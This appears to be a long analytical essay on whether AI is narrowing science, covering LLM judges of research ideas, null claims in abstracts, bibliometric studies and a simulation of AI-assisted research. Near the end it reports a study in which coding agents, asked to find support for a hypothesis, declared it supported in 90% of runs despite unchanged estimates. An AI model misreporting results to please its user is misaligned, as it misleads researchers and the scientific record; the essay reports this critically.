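Yu and colleagues checked the judges they had used for their own results against the expert ratings from the 2024 study. The originality scores correlated with the experts' at 0.36 to 0.38. A second judge, which first retrieved related papers, reached 0.39, but this may be too high because they had used the same ideas while developing it. These correlations are barely higher than those in the Chicago study, even though the judges are newer.

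Artiles and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare finished research reports instead of bare ideas. Its choices matched those of individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts' choices matched each other's 58% of the time. It also matched the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs. Ten pairs is a very small sample, and the uncertainty range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

Bao and colleagues are right that LLM judges agree only weakly with scientists. But by the bell-curve formula, the 61% agreement they accept as a human standard corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, almost exactly the maximum of 0.35 that they regard as a failure in the LLM judges. The more serious evidence against the judges comes from Sinhahajari and colleagues, who found that the judges favoured questions that experts liked less. Averaging many scores removes random disagreement, but not a shared preference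 for AI-written ideas.

### What experts' ratings leave out

All these tests treat human opinion as the right answer. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) challenges the assumption that this opinion stays fixed. Developers tune their systems to match scientists' ratings from one point in time, so the improvement may not last if scientists' criteria later change.

The 2025 study that carried out human and AI ideas found that scientists' opinions of them can also be wrong. A reward model that perfectly reproduced scientists' first impressions would reproduce their mistakes too.

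One alternative is to train models on results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes 11,488 pairs of research ideas from 724 public leaderboards, which rank methods by their performance on a standard test. Given a research goal and two ideas, a model predicts which will perform better, and the leaderboard shows which one did. Predicting performance is more useful than predicting taste, but the training data can only include ideas that researchers have already tried on the same test.

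The Chicago reward model learned from ratings of AI-written hypotheses, very few of which proposed that an effect is absent, so its accuracy on null hypotheses is unknown. If it scores them too low, training a hypothesis generator with it could make AI systems even less likely to propose, for example, that joint liability has no effect.

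## Whether published science has changed since ChatGPT

If many scientists rely on AI for ideas and wording, the models' tendency not to propose that an effect is absent could spread to published papers. Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in 38,863,847 papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. About three of those years came after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

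They found that after 2022 a growing share of abstracts contained no claim of absence, and that research moved quickly away from where it had been in 2010. In medicine, the range of research also began to shrink. They summarise this as "AI renders human knowledge less divergent and less prone to negation", and add that it reinforces the concern that reckless use of AI harms science. These claims are causal, but the team compared all papers before ChatGPT with all papers after it, rather than papers written with AI and papers written without it.

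### Abstracts without null claims

The team applied the null-hypothesis classifier to abstracts and counted a paper as lacking null claims if the classifier found none in its abstract. On average over the whole period, 74% of papers in medicine and 77% in social science lacked them. The share was falling before 2022, so null claims were becoming more common, but it rose sharply after 2022.

The change of direction makes the result interesting, because ChatGPT could not have caused a steady rise since 2010. But the result only shows roughly when something changed.

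A null claim in an abstract also differs from the null hypotheses in the survey study because it is usually a result, and often a minor one. For example, an abstract on joint-liability loans might report that group lending raised repayment and that the borrowers' age made no difference. This paper would count as containing a null claim, even though its authors proposed an effect and found one.

The measure is also sensitive to the length of abstracts. If each sentence has a chance $p$ of being a null claim, independently of the others, the share of abstracts with $n$ sentences that lack one is

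$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 3%, this gives 74% for ten sentences, the same as the average in medicine, and 78% for eight. Shorter abstracts could therefore raise the share by four percentage points even if scientists were just as willing to report an absence. Counting null claims per sentence would largely remove this problem.

### How far a field has moved, and how wide it is

The other two measures use embeddings. One is the distance between a field's centre in a given year and its centre in 2010. The other is the change in the field's radius, or how widely its papers spread around the centre, from one year to the next. With $c_t$ for the centre in year $t$ and $R_t$ for the radius, the measures are

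$$D_t = \lVert c_t - c_{2010} \rVert, \qquad r_t = \frac{R_t}{R_{t-1}}$$

After ChatGPT's release, $D_t$ grew quickly. In medicine, the radius first expanded and then contracted.

The growth in $D_t$ is poor evidence that knowledge has become less divergent. Suppose studies of loan repayment lie on a line from 0 (purely economic) to 20 (purely psychological). Three studies from 2010 are at 2, 6 and 10, and three later ones are at 8, 12 and 16. The centre has moved from 6 to 12, but the studies are as far apart as before. If anything, the field has diverged from its earlier ideas.

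The radius is more relevant, but a yearly ratio can make a small reversal look large. If a field's radius goes from 100 to 105, 110 and then 108, the last ratio is below 1, yet the field is still 8% wider than at the start. Bao and colleagues write that AI "collapses" the knowledge space in medicine, but the radius would have to fall well below its level before ChatGPT to justify that word. They don't claim a collapse in social science.

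Some of the movement may also come from research *about* AI. Since 2022, doctors have tested chatbots on medical exams and psychologists have studied how people talk to them. A sudden increase in papers on a new subject shifts a field's centre, even if AI contributed no ideas to them.

### Other things that changed around 2022

The pandemic might instead explain the rise in abstracts without null claims. In 2020 and 2021, many trials tested existing drugs against Covid-19 and found no benefit. As such trials became rarer, the share of medical abstracts without a null claim would have risen again. The pandemic is a less convincing explanation for the movement of the centre, because it should have moved medicine away from its 2010 position well before ChatGPT, and medicine should have moved partly back as Covid research declined.

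A change in the mix of papers could have the same effect. Suppose half of the abstracts in one group of journals contain a null claim, compared with a fifth in all other journals. If the first group's share of papers falls from 20% to 10%, the share of all abstracts without a null claim rises from 74% to 77%, even though no journal or author has changed.

The mix can also change because of the database. Bao and colleagues took the dates of scientists' first publications from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works and one of the few sources that could supply 39 million papers in two fields. If the papers also came from there, the mix could have changed in the month ChatGPT was released because of missing abstracts. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) reports that OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's closed-access papers in November 2022 and did the same for Elsevier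 two years later. According to Library Learning Space (2025), 22.5% of Elsevier articles from 2022 to 2024 still have an abstract in OpenAlex.

This coincidence matters less than it seems to, because the removal affected old papers as well as new ones. Augustyn (2023), in *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?*, complained that abstracts had disappeared even from papers that had them in earlier copies of the database. A copy of OpenAlex that extends to 2025 would therefore lack closed-access abstracts from every year, and their absence alone would not produce a sudden change in papers published after 2022.

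A better candidate is the closure in December 2021 of Microsoft Academic Graph, the database OpenAlex was built on. OpenAlex inherited its abstracts and has had to find newer ones elsewhere. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) found that the number of articles with no identified source fell significantly in 2022, and suggests the closure as a possible reason. So OpenAlex's records changed at about the time the share of abstracts without null claims began to rise.

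*OpenAlex* (2025) counts 107.3 million records without an abstract, 40% of the total. If a study treated a missing abstract as one without null claims, each one would add to the apparent decline in negation. If it excluded those papers, the rest might not be typical. The problem should be smaller in medicine than in social science, because OpenAlex can also draw on PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) found an abstract in OpenAlex for 99.4% of a sample of 4,000 biomedical papers.

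Even when OpenAlex has an abstract, the text may be faulty. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, checked 10,000 abstracts and found faults in 12%. Some stopped in mid-sentence, often at exactly 200 characters, and others contained only the conclusion. Such fragments have fewer sentences in which a null claim could appear. But the share of faulty abstracts fell from 10.8% for papers of the 2010s to 6.5% for those since 2020, which should have made null claims look more common in recent years. This problem might help explain the fall before 2022, but not the rise afterwards.

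### AI that changes the wording

Scientists may also have used ChatGPT to edit abstracts without changing the findings. A chatbot might turn "There was no significant difference in repayment" into "Repayment was comparable across loan types", which the classifier could easily miss. Embeddings depend on wording, so a shared chatbot style could shift a field's centre and reduce its radius even if scientists kept studying the same things.

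The timing makes this explanation more likely than a change in hypotheses. A medical trial published in 2023 usually began years earlier, so ChatGPT could not have suggested its hypothesis, but the researchers could have used ChatGPT to polish the abstract a week before submission. Any effect of AI in the first year or so was therefore probably on writing. An effect on the choice of hypotheses should appear later, and should take longer to appear in clinical trials than in quick online surveys.

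The effect of editing would be fairly easy to measure. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), De Vaan and colleagues had an LLM rewrite abstracts posted on arXiv before ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues could do the same with medical abstracts from 2019 and run their classifier on both versions. If 26% of the originals contained a null claim and only 22% of the rewritten ones did, editing alone could raise the share of abstracts without null claims by four percentage points in a literature where everyone used AI.

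AI can also change the mix of papers by making some scientists more productive. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study of more than two million preprints in which LLM use was associated with up to 60% more manuscripts. If the scientists who use LLMs most work on subjects where null claims are rare, their extra papers will make such claims rarer overall. AI would then have contributed to the change without discouraging anyone from making null claims.

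### A design that would isolate the effect of AI

A stronger study would follow scientists who started to use AI and similar scientists who did not. If $A$ is the share of abstracts without null claims among users and $N$ is the share among non-users, the estimated effect is

$$(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the share rises from 74% to 80% among AI users and from 74% to 77% among non-users. The pandemic, the database and anything else that affected both groups equally would account for three percentage points of the users' increase, leaving three for AI. The estimate is sound only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. It also depends on knowing who used AI, which is hard when many authors don't disclose it.

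An experiment would avoid both problems. A journal could offer AI editing to a random half of submitting authors and compare the abstracts of the two halves. To study hypotheses, a university could give randomly chosen research groups early access to an AI system for planning projects. That experiment would take years, because the groups would have to finish and publish their projects.

Clinical trial registries could help to separate changes in findings from changes in wording. Researchers register the main outcome they will measure before a trial begins, and many later add the result. If registered results showed no effect as often as before but abstracts reported such results less often, the writing would have changed. If the share of registered results showing no effect had fallen, researchers might be choosing different hypotheses.

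### The *Nature* study of 41 million papers

Evans's earlier study with three colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), avoids one weakness of the before-and-after comparison because it separates papers that use AI from papers that do not. The study, which *Nature* published in January 2026, covers papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out social science, so medicine is the only field that the two studies clearly share.

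The team trained a language model to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period studied predates chatbots. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which summarises data and which many scientists would call statistics. A biologist who had ChatGPT write half a paper but didn't mention it in the title or abstract would be counted as a non-user.

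Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for the others.

The definition of an AI user may explain part of the gap in output. A scientist counts as a user after a single AI paper, and those who write more papers have more chances to write one. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, 63% of scientists with 100 papers would count as users, but only 10% of those with ten papers. Users would then be more productive on average even if AI had no effect. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which strengthens the result. But the output of two such scientists may still diverge if one later joins a large, well-funded laboratory with AI specialists.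 The team acknowledges that it cannot fully establish cause.

The team measured topical range by sampling AI and non-AI papers and calculating how much of the embedding space each sample covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less at the median. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

This finding compares two groups of papers, though it is often reported as a shrinking of science. If a library with 992 books on every subject adds eight on baking, the baking books cover a narrower range than eight books picked at random, but the library hasn't lost any subjects. AI would narrow science as a whole only if it drew researchers away from other topics. Papers that share any specialised method might also cluster, partly because they share its vocabulary. Comparing AI papers with papers that use, say, electron microscopes would show whether AI papers cluster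 unusually closely.

AI could plausibly draw scientists away from less popular problems. *AI has supercharged scientists* (Zhao, 2026) describes a loop in which popular problems lead scientists to build large datasets, the datasets make AI useful, and the resulting advances attract more scientists to the same problems. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was related to how much data a topic had, but hardly at all to its funding priority or earlier impact.

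The figure of 22% less engagement means that papers citing the same earlier work were 22% less likely to cite one another when that work used AI. Hao and colleagues call these groups of papers "lonely crowds" and argue that they lead to overlapping research. Some pairs of papers that did not cite each other were extremely similar.

But low engagement can also be a sign that a paper is widely useful. A program that predicts protein structures may help one team study malaria and another design a detergent, and the two teams have no reason to cite each other. In line with this, the papers that cited an AI paper covered 3.46% *more* ground than those that cited a non-AI paper.

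### What other researchers make of the narrowing

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, told Zhao that the results should set off "loud alarm bells", because AI benefits individuals at the expense of science as a collective effort. Other commentators dispute how bad the narrowing is, or whether AI caused it. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) warns against treating the figures as absolutes and points out that a smaller range of topics isn't necessarily bad. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work may help scientists replicate results and reach solid solutions. If ten teams test the same explanation of loan repayment, scientists explore fewer questions but can better judge whether that explanation is right.

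Researchers also disagree about what counts as using AI. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) criticise earlier studies that searched for AI-related words, since these mix papers that use AI with papers that discuss it. Hao and colleagues used a trained classifier instead, but it also accepts papers about AI. This was the main reason Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with only 80% of the classifier's AI labels when Bao and colleagues applied the classifier to papers by their survey participants.

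Castro-Torres and colleagues had an LLM extract the sentences about methods from each abstract and decide whether the study had used AI. Across 227 million works, those that used AI were still concentrated in fewer topics, so the narrowing does not seem to depend on the looser definition. These works also received more citations and had higher retraction rates, except in some physical sciences and engineering, where retraction rates were not higher. The retractions are a reason not to treat the extra citations as proof of better science.

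Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) studied over a million papers in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* and reached a more favourable conclusion. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they define as a combination of novelty and citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining known ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem did relatively better at introducing new concepts. This is compatible with the *Nature* result, because each paper can be unusual for its field while the papers as a group resemble one another. But the citations may partly reflect AI's popularity. One of the study's measures also uses citations over ten years, and no paper written with ChatGPT is old enough to have a full count.

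Requarth blames how science rewards scientists. Those who need steady papers and grants will choose safe projects, and AI lets them finish these faster. The pressure is older than ChatGPT. In a 2015 survey that Requarth cites, 69% of scientists from a large American association said that the focus on quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. If Requarth is right, taking AI away would not make scientists much more willing to take risks.

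The effect of AI could also change as models improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical work by Gans in which AI fills the gaps between things scientists already know. As long as AI can fill only small gaps, it makes familiar subjects easier to study, and scientists stay close to them. Once it can fill large gaps, exploring distant subjects becomes worthwhile. On this account, decades of data on support vector machines are little help in predicting what scientists will do with the models of late 2026.

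Evidence from grant applications more closely reflects how scientists use chatbots today. Ding and colleagues cite research on proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, which found that those written with AI assistance were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. If the AI assistance caused both differences, it would narrow the range of research before any experiment began, and the effect would take several years to appear in published papers.

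## What the simulation of AI-assisted research shows

Bao and colleagues also built a simulation of how growing use of AI could affect what a field knows. It is a formula for the error in a field's estimates, averaged over 20,000 imaginary questions. They call it agent-based, but it contains no simulated scientists or AI systems that make decisions.

### How the model works

Each question is about the size of an effect. For researchers who study loans, one question might be how much joint liability raises repayment, and another how much weekly meetings raise it. Most of the true effects are small, with about two-thirds below 1 on the model's scale and only about 5% above 2.

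No study measures an effect exactly. The estimate from study $i$ of question $j$ is

$$\hat\theta_{i,j} = \theta_j + B_j + \varepsilon_{i,j}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the true effect, $B_j$ is a bias that all studies of the question share, and $\varepsilon_{i,j}$ is an error with typical size $\sigma$. Loan studies would share a bias if they all used records that left out borrowers who had moved away. The errors can also be partly alike, and $\rho$ measures how strongly they correlate from one study to another.

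When a field averages $n$ studies of a question, its expected squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = B^2 + \sigma^2\rho + \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

More studies reduce only the last term. The first two stay the same however many studies the field carries out.

Bao and colleagues then vary the share of research that uses AI from none to all. As that share rises, the simulation produces more studies, but also more correlated errors, more shared bias and fewer published null results.

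| Setting | No AI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per question ($n$) | 3 | 30 |
| Correlation between errors ($\rho$) | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Bias from shared blind spots | 0 | 0.10 |
| Null results suppressed ($s$) | 90% | 98% |

Ten times as many studies sounds like a huge gain, but studies that repeat one another's mistakes add little. The number of independent studies that $n$ correlated ones are worth is

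$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Thirty studies with a correlation of 0.20 provide as much evidence as 30/6.8, or about 4.4, independent studies. The three human studies provide as much as about 2.9, so ten times as many studies yield only about 50% more evidence. At a correlation of 0.20, even a million studies would provide no more evidence than five independent ones.

### What missing null results do to an average

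The model treats the estimates that studies of a question could produce as a bell curve centred on the true effect. Every estimate above zero gets published. An estimate below zero counts as a null result, and gets published only with probability $1-s$. This shifts the published average upwards by

$$B_{\text{sel}} = \sigma\,\frac{s\,\varphi(z)}{1-s\,\Phi(-z)}, \qquad z=\frac{\theta}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(-z)$ is the share of estimates that fall below zero.

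Suppose joint liability has no effect on repayment and a typical study is wrong by 5 percentage points ($\sigma$). Half of the estimates are below zero. If 98% of those go unpublished, the published average rises by $0.77\sigma$, and joint liability seems to raise repayment by about 3.8 points. If the true effect is 10 points, or $2\sigma$, only about 2% of estimates are below zero, so the published average rises by $0.05\sigma$, to about 10.3 points. More studies can't correct either average, because the same share of them goes unpublished.

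Splitting the curve at zero simplifies the mathematics, but real publication bias works differently. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) uses statistical significance as the dividing line, which usually means that an estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. An estimate that joint liability raises repayment by 4 points would be published in the Chicago model but would count as a null result under this definition.

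The choice of dividing line changes which effects the published average distorts. If 98% of non-significant estimates went unpublished, the published average would be about 13.7 for a true effect of 10 points and about 11.5 for a true effect of 5. A true effect of zero would still average zero, because significant results in the two directions would cancel out. Bao and colleagues conclude that suppression barely affects large effects and distorts the smallest ones most. That conclusion depends on splitting the curve at zero, and their model probably understates the distortion of moderate effects.

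### A mix of humans and AI

Bao and colleagues define a field's net knowledge as 1 minus its average squared error. As the AI share increases, net knowledge first rises, because the extra studies cancel out random error. It later falls, because each extra study helps less while correlation, bias and suppression keep growing. Net knowledge is therefore highest with a mix of human and AI research.

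The settings in the table fix only the two ends of the scale. If the settings change in a straight line between them, the formula gives a peak of about 0.65 when AI does roughly a quarter of the research. On the same assumption, every AI share up to about 90% is better than no AI. Someone could use this model to argue for far more AI in science than most fields have today.

Some settings remove the peak, although Bao and colleagues write that other settings would only move it. If full automation raises the correlation only to 0.02, the blind-spot bias only to 0.01 and suppression only to 90.5%, all three harms are still present, but net knowledge rises all the way to full automation. Whether a mix is best therefore depends on how large the harms are. Bao and colleagues link the suppression rates to their survey but give no evidence for the other numbers they chose.

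### Mature fields

The second result is that mature fields should use less AI, because they already have many studies and gain little from more. For example, if a field has 100 human studies of each question, the formula gives it a net knowledge score of 0.82. In the extreme case where AI replaces them with 1,000 studies at the settings for full automation, the score falls to 0.50.

The simulation models AI studies replacing human ones. It gives all studies of a question the same correlation, so a higher AI share makes every study, including the human ones, more like the others. In reality, 900 new AI studies of joint liability would not change the errors in 100 old human ones. An economist reviewing the evidence could average the two groups separately and give the AI group less weight. The result is a reasonable warning for a field that stops doing human studies, but it doesn't show that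 a mature field loses anything by adding AI studies to those it already has.

### Where the fall from 0.76 to 0.47 comes from

The third result is that suppressing null results deepens the loss. Under full automation, net knowledge is 0.76 if no null results are suppressed and 0.47 if 98% of them are. Bao and colleagues present this difference as the effect of AI's suppression of null results, but the comparison also removes the suppression already practiced by human scientists, which the model sets at 90%.

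| Null results suppressed | No AI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 90%, the human level | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 98%, the AI level | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Bao and colleagues report the figures for full automation. Those for no AI are new calculations from their formula and settings.

About 0.23 of the 0.29 fall comes from the level of suppression already present in human research, and only about 0.06 comes from AI's extra suppression. Full automation lowers net knowledge by 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.47, compared with the modelled version of current human research. In every row of the table, full automation does better than no AI. It falls behind current human research only because Bao and colleagues assume that it also suppresses more null results.

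Ending suppression would raise a field's score from 0.50 to 0.66 even if the field never used AI. Some of that improvement may be achievable. Briggs and colleagues cite a psychology study in which 96% of ordinary articles had significant results, compared with 44% of registered reports.

Their findings also make it hard to say how much worse AI is. They used LLMs to classify 101,475 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Of the articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and about 2% reported only null results. Yet if three-quarters of political scientists' hypotheses were true and a typical test had a 25% chance of detecting a real effect, about 80% of tests should find no significant effect.

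To explain the gap, Briggs and colleagues estimate that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to be published, which corresponds to suppressing 90% to 99% of null results. Most of the articles appeared before ChatGPT, yet this range includes both the Chicago model's human rate of 90% and its AI rate of 98%. The comparison is loose because the two studies define a null result differently, but the supposed difference between humans and AI is smaller than the uncertainty about humans alone.

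The scores can show which direction a change pushes a field in, but they aren't a realistic measure of how much the field knows. On the model's scale, the average true effect is about 0.8. Someone who knew this and guessed 0.8 for every question, without doing any studies, would score about 0.64, which is higher than both human research and full automation score at their assumed levels of suppression.

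### What an existence proof can show

Bao and colleagues describe the simulation as an "existence proof" of the consequences of reckless AI use. It gives one example of how a field could carry out ten times as many studies and end up knowing slightly less. It can't show how likely this is, because that depends on settings the researchers chose.

The simulation's most important assumption is that AI never reduces bias. More AI always means more correlation, larger blind spots and more suppression of null results, and the only benefit of AI is speed. If AI instead helped scientists write up and publish null results, so that suppression fell to 50%, full automation would score about 0.70 with every other setting unchanged.

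AI can already help uncover one kind of bias, which arises when a published result depends on how its authors chose to analyse the data. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents re-analyse ten published papers in every way that a separate agent judged valid. For joint-liability loans, one such choice would be whether to count a late payment as a default. The work cost between $28 and $96 per paper. In two of the papers, no valid analysis gave a significant result in the published direction. In five, the authors claimed that a result was robust, but their own data did not support this.

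The agents decided which analyses were valid and which statistical test to apply, so other experts might disagree with some of these verdicts. The ten papers were also not a random sample. Even so, few human teams have the resources to check papers this thoroughly, and a field that did so routinely would have less shared bias.

### Do AI systems share errors and hide null results?

The assumption that AI makes errors more alike has better evidence behind it. In an earlier part of their study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. The agents disagreed much as human analysts do, but over a narrower range. All 150 estimated a trend with the same standard type of regression. In a similar study, 58% of human teams measured relative changes instead. The wording of the agents' instructions may explain part of this difference.

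The choice of model also mattered. 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet chose one statistic to measure market efficiency, while every agent running on Claude Opus chose another. In the Chicago survey study, hypotheses from different companies' models were as similar to each other as those from a single company's models, but using a mix of models for data analysis may make errors less alike. When the agents saw five top-rated reports, many copied their methods, and most of the disagreement among agents using the same kind of measure disappeared. The correlation therefore depends partly on how people organise the work, and a higher AI share may not always raise it by the same amount.

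The evidence that AI suppresses more null results is weaker. Bao and colleagues say their survey supports the 98% rate, but the survey measured how often AI models propose that an effect is absent. The simulation needs the rate at which null results go unpublished after a study finds them. An AI system might always predict that joint liability raises repayment and still honestly report a study that found it didn't.

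Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested something closer to this. They ran two AI coding agents 20 times each to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. The agents reported null results at least as often as the human teams did. In a sample of 20 human teams, 58.5% of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, compared with 60.8% for OpenAI's Codex and 76.8% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

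That changed when the researchers told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates stayed almost the same, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%. An AI system can evidently hide a null result if its user wants it to. In the Chicago model, suppression rises with the amount of AI a field uses, but here it rose because the researchers changed their instructions.

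Alizadeh and colleagues also found that the agents' methods were at least as varied as the human teams', which is evidence against a large rise in correlation. But when the agents combined several measures of support for social policy into one scale, both departed from the human results in the same direction, and averaging would not remove an error like that.

### A simulation in which scientists make choices

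The Chicago model takes the harm from AI as an input. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026), the harm instead results from what simulated researchers do. Each of 100 agents makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to study a problem, and the value of one decision can depend on the others. For instance, a method for analysing loan records might work well only if the lender records late payments. In each round, an agent copies a more successful neighbour, tries changing one decision within its own expertise, or asks an AI system, which can advise on 10 of the 20 decisions.

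In one version, the AI advised every agent to copy the current leader's choices on those ten decisions. This reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average, but moderate use of AI still improved the community's results when those decisions had little to do with the other ten. When the two sets were closely connected, the advice helped little, and heavy use made results worse.

Communities whose members had broader expertise often progressed faster with this AI at first but ended up with worse results than they would have had without it. This happened because everyone in the community settled too early on an approach that was good but not the best. Fazelpour and colleagues did not assume that capable communities would lose from AI. The result gives some support to the Chicago warning about mature fields.

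In another version, the AI recommends to each agent the single change that would most improve its own approach. This helped under a much wider range of conditions, and when agents used it sparingly, the community kept as much variety as it would have without AI. The simulated AI has an unrealistic advantage, since it has exact information about how each agent's decisions fit together. To advise an economist this well, a real system would need information that rarely appears in a paper, such as which lender will share its records and which villages will agree to take part.
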